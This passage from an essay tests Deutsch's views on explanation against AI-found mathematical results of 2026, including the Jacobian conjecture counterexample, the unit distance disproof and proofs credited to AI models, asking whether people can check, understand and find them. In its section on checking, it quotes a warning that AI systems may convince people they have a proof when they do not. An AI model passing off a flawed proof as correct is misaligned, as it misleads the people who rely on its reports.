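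This is plausible, at least for the last few tens of thousands of years, since human brains don't seem to have changed much in that time. If so, people may be able to find an idea even if they have failed to find it for a very long time. But that ability can be worth very little in practice, since people may go longer than recorded history without using it.

### Three abilities in mathematics

In 2026 AI systems solved a series of famous mathematical problems, which makes it possible to test separately whether people can check, understand and find the same results. Checking a result means establishing that it is correct, understanding it means knowing why it is true well enough to explain and adapt it, and finding it means coming up with it without having seen it. Complexity theorists have a precise theory of the gap between checking and finding, but nobody has an equally good theory of understanding.

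The Jacobian conjecture shows how much the three can differ. It is about rules that use only polynomials, which are sums of terms such as 3x²y, to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how much a rule stretches space around each point. If the determinant is never zero, the rule never merges points that are close enough together. The conjecture was that such a rule never merges any points at all, so another polynomial rule can always undo it.

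The mathematician Ott-Heinrich Keller stated the Jacobian conjecture in its general form in 1939. According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, several people claimed to have proved it, including the well-known mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, but all the proofs contained subtle errors.

On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample on social media. His announcement credited another person, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question, and the AI system Claude Fable with work that led to the answer. The rule turns three numbers x, y and z into three others, the last of which is

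2x − 3x²y − x³z.

The inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second input, for example, the last number of the output is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Another short calculation shows that the Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, so if the conjecture were true, the rule would never give different inputs the same output. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), dated the same day, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed the result with a computer proof checker.

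Finding the rule was much harder than checking it. The mathematician Terence Tao explains why in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The determinant of a rule this complicated would normally contain many terms that vary from point to point, and all of them have to cancel. This requires solving 1,329 equations with only 120 adjustable coefficients in each of the rule's three polynomials. Tao thinks a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find a solution.

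Within a day of the announcement, Tao had also published an explanation of why the rule works, building on what others had already noticed. Multiplying a linear factor such as t + 2 by a quadratic one such as (t + 3)(t + 5) gives the same product as multiplying t + 3 by (t + 2)(t + 5), or t + 5 by (t + 2)(t + 3). So three different inputs give the same output. But if the linear factor differs from both factors of the quadratic, a small change to the input moves each factor only slightly and it stays clear which is which, so nearby inputs never give the same output.

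The last step is to choose a set of such inputs that polynomials can turn into ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao confirms by calculation that a certain choice works, but he calls it a miracle and says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen try to explain the formulas more directly. They can explain which terms appear, but not the numbers in front of them.

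People could check this result almost at once and understood most of it within days, but they hadn't found it in 87 years. Tao explained it by studying the rule itself, with some help from an AI chatbot. He didn't need to run Fable or know how it had reached the answer. The ability to emulate a smarter system, which is so important to Deutsch's argument about computers, therefore played no part in understanding the result.

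### The unit distance conjecture

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in a plane that can be exactly 1 apart. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős used a square grid to produce many such pairs. The number 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so from any point in the grid there are 16 steps of length √65, such as one to the right and eight up. Shrinking the grid so that √65 becomes 1 gives every point that isn't near the edge 16 others at distance 1. Larger numbers can allow more steps, but the gain is slow. The number of pairs grows like n to the power of 1 + c/log log n, where c is a constant, so the exponent falls towards 1 as n grows.

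Erdős believed that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had found arrangements that do. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues (2026) give a simplified proof and reflect on it. For one example, they calculate that the exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed excess refutes the conjecture.

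The points of a square grid correspond to numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these numbers with richer number systems that need more and more dimensions, and projected the resulting grids onto the plane. As the number of dimensions grows, the number of steps of length 1 from each point grows fast enough to outweigh the extra points.

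People had little trouble understanding the proof. Daniel Litt, one of the nine, wrote that it didn't take long to become convinced that it was correct. Will Sawin understood it well enough to simplify it and identify its limits. He saw that the construction needs only one prime number where the model had used many, and he worked out why the same idea runs into serious obstacles with two related problems.

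It is less clear why nobody had found it before. According to Thomas Bloom, a good mathematician had to spend a long time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, expect that other number systems would help, and know the relevant part of number theory. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample with other number systems, but he limited the number of dimensions because letting it grow is hard to think through and often fails. Sawin explains that any one fixed system gives the same bound that Erdős had, so there was no sign that changing the system would help.

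Melanie Matchett Wood thinks these experts would have found a counterexample if they had come together a month earlier to look for one and had spent as much time on it as they did on studying the model's solution. Nobody can test this, and Tsimerman notes that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious. If Wood is right, the case supports Deutsch, because the model's advantages were patience and wide knowledge, which are close to speed and memory. But the experts had no reason to come together or to look in that direction, and a system that looks there without being told to will make the discovery first.

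### Measuring the missing hint

Timothy Gowers suggests a way to measure what the experts were missing. The difficulty of a proof is the length of the shortest hint that would let an expert reconstruct it. An expert without a hint of k bits could try all 2ᵏ possible hints, so he proposes a measure like

2ᵏ + t,

where t is the time the expert needs to finish the proof after getting the hint. This resembles the cost of universal search, except that the searcher starts with everything an expert knows.

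For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample. This takes only one bit, since the alternative is to look for a proof. But Gowers thinks it should count for more, because most experts were confident that the conjecture was true. Sawin suggested another hint, which is to try number systems with more and more dimensions while keeping the primes small. Gowers guesses that the complete hint would be fairly short.

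Gowers was relieved to learn that the model had disproved the conjecture rather than proved it. He could imagine a machine trying many things and finding a counterexample by luck, while a proof would probably have required a major new idea. He suspected AI might be better than people only at problems with short hints. But he bet progress wouldn't stop there, and within six months AI systems had solved problems of the other kind.

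One problem is to find the smallest number of colours that can paint the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey proved that four colours aren't enough, using a network of 1,581 points. OpenAI later released a model's proof that five aren't enough either. The model proved that if any colouring with five colours worked, a certain well-behaved kind would work too, and then that no colouring of this kind does. Mathematicians had studied well-behaved colourings before, but nobody had used them to settle the question for all colourings. In *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch says he first assumed that the model had searched cleverly for a larger network. He concluded that search had reached its limits and the model had found the new approach that was needed.

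Aaronson reports an even clearer case from November, when Anthropic released a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. Soon afterwards, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Those two proofs came out on the same day and give slightly different bounds. A lucky counterexample could not have proved either result.

These results are awkward for Deutsch's account of what an explainer is. He wrote in his essay that nobody would create an AGI by defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it. Developers train language models this way, and Arul Shankar, another of the nine mathematicians, concluded from the unit distance proof that current models can have original and ingenious ideas. Deutsch could say that the models have become explainers, in which case he was wrong about how to make one. Or he could say that a system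 can make great discoveries without being an explainer. But then being an explainer matters less than he thought, since systems that aren't explainers could still outperform people at research.

### Authors who did not have the idea

This division of labour is starting to affect how mathematicians publish. In *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026), Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved a problem that had been open for decades. Given the cost of each possible link in a network, their method finds the cheapest way to connect everything, in a number of steps that grows only in proportion to the number of links. Aaronson reports that they credited an AI model with the main ideas and said their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them. They understood the result well enough to check it and improve its presentation but, by their own account,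 didn't discover it.

Not every author does this work. *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, from the organisers of a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. For the 2027 conference, each submission must include a video in which an author explains the work. The rule suggests that being an author of a proof is no longer good evidence of understanding it, but not that the results are beyond human understanding.

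Checking also gets harder as proofs get longer. Victor Wang notes that the unit distance argument was fairly easy to verify because it was short, and that people might have been less willing to check the details of a longer one. Wood warns that it will often be easier for AI systems to convince people that they have a proof than to produce a correct one. Formal proof checkers largely solve this problem for results that someone has translated into the checker's language, but a person who relies on a checker learns only that the result is true.

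The mathematics of 2026 so far supports Deutsch on understanding. People could follow the arguments in the cases they have studied closely, and the remaining gaps, such as Tao's miracle, don't look permanent. However, these are mostly short arguments built from known mathematics, so they only weakly test whether anything is beyond human minds. If AI systems make discoveries faster than people can study them, many ideas could remain unfamiliar to everyone, even though people could learn any one of them.
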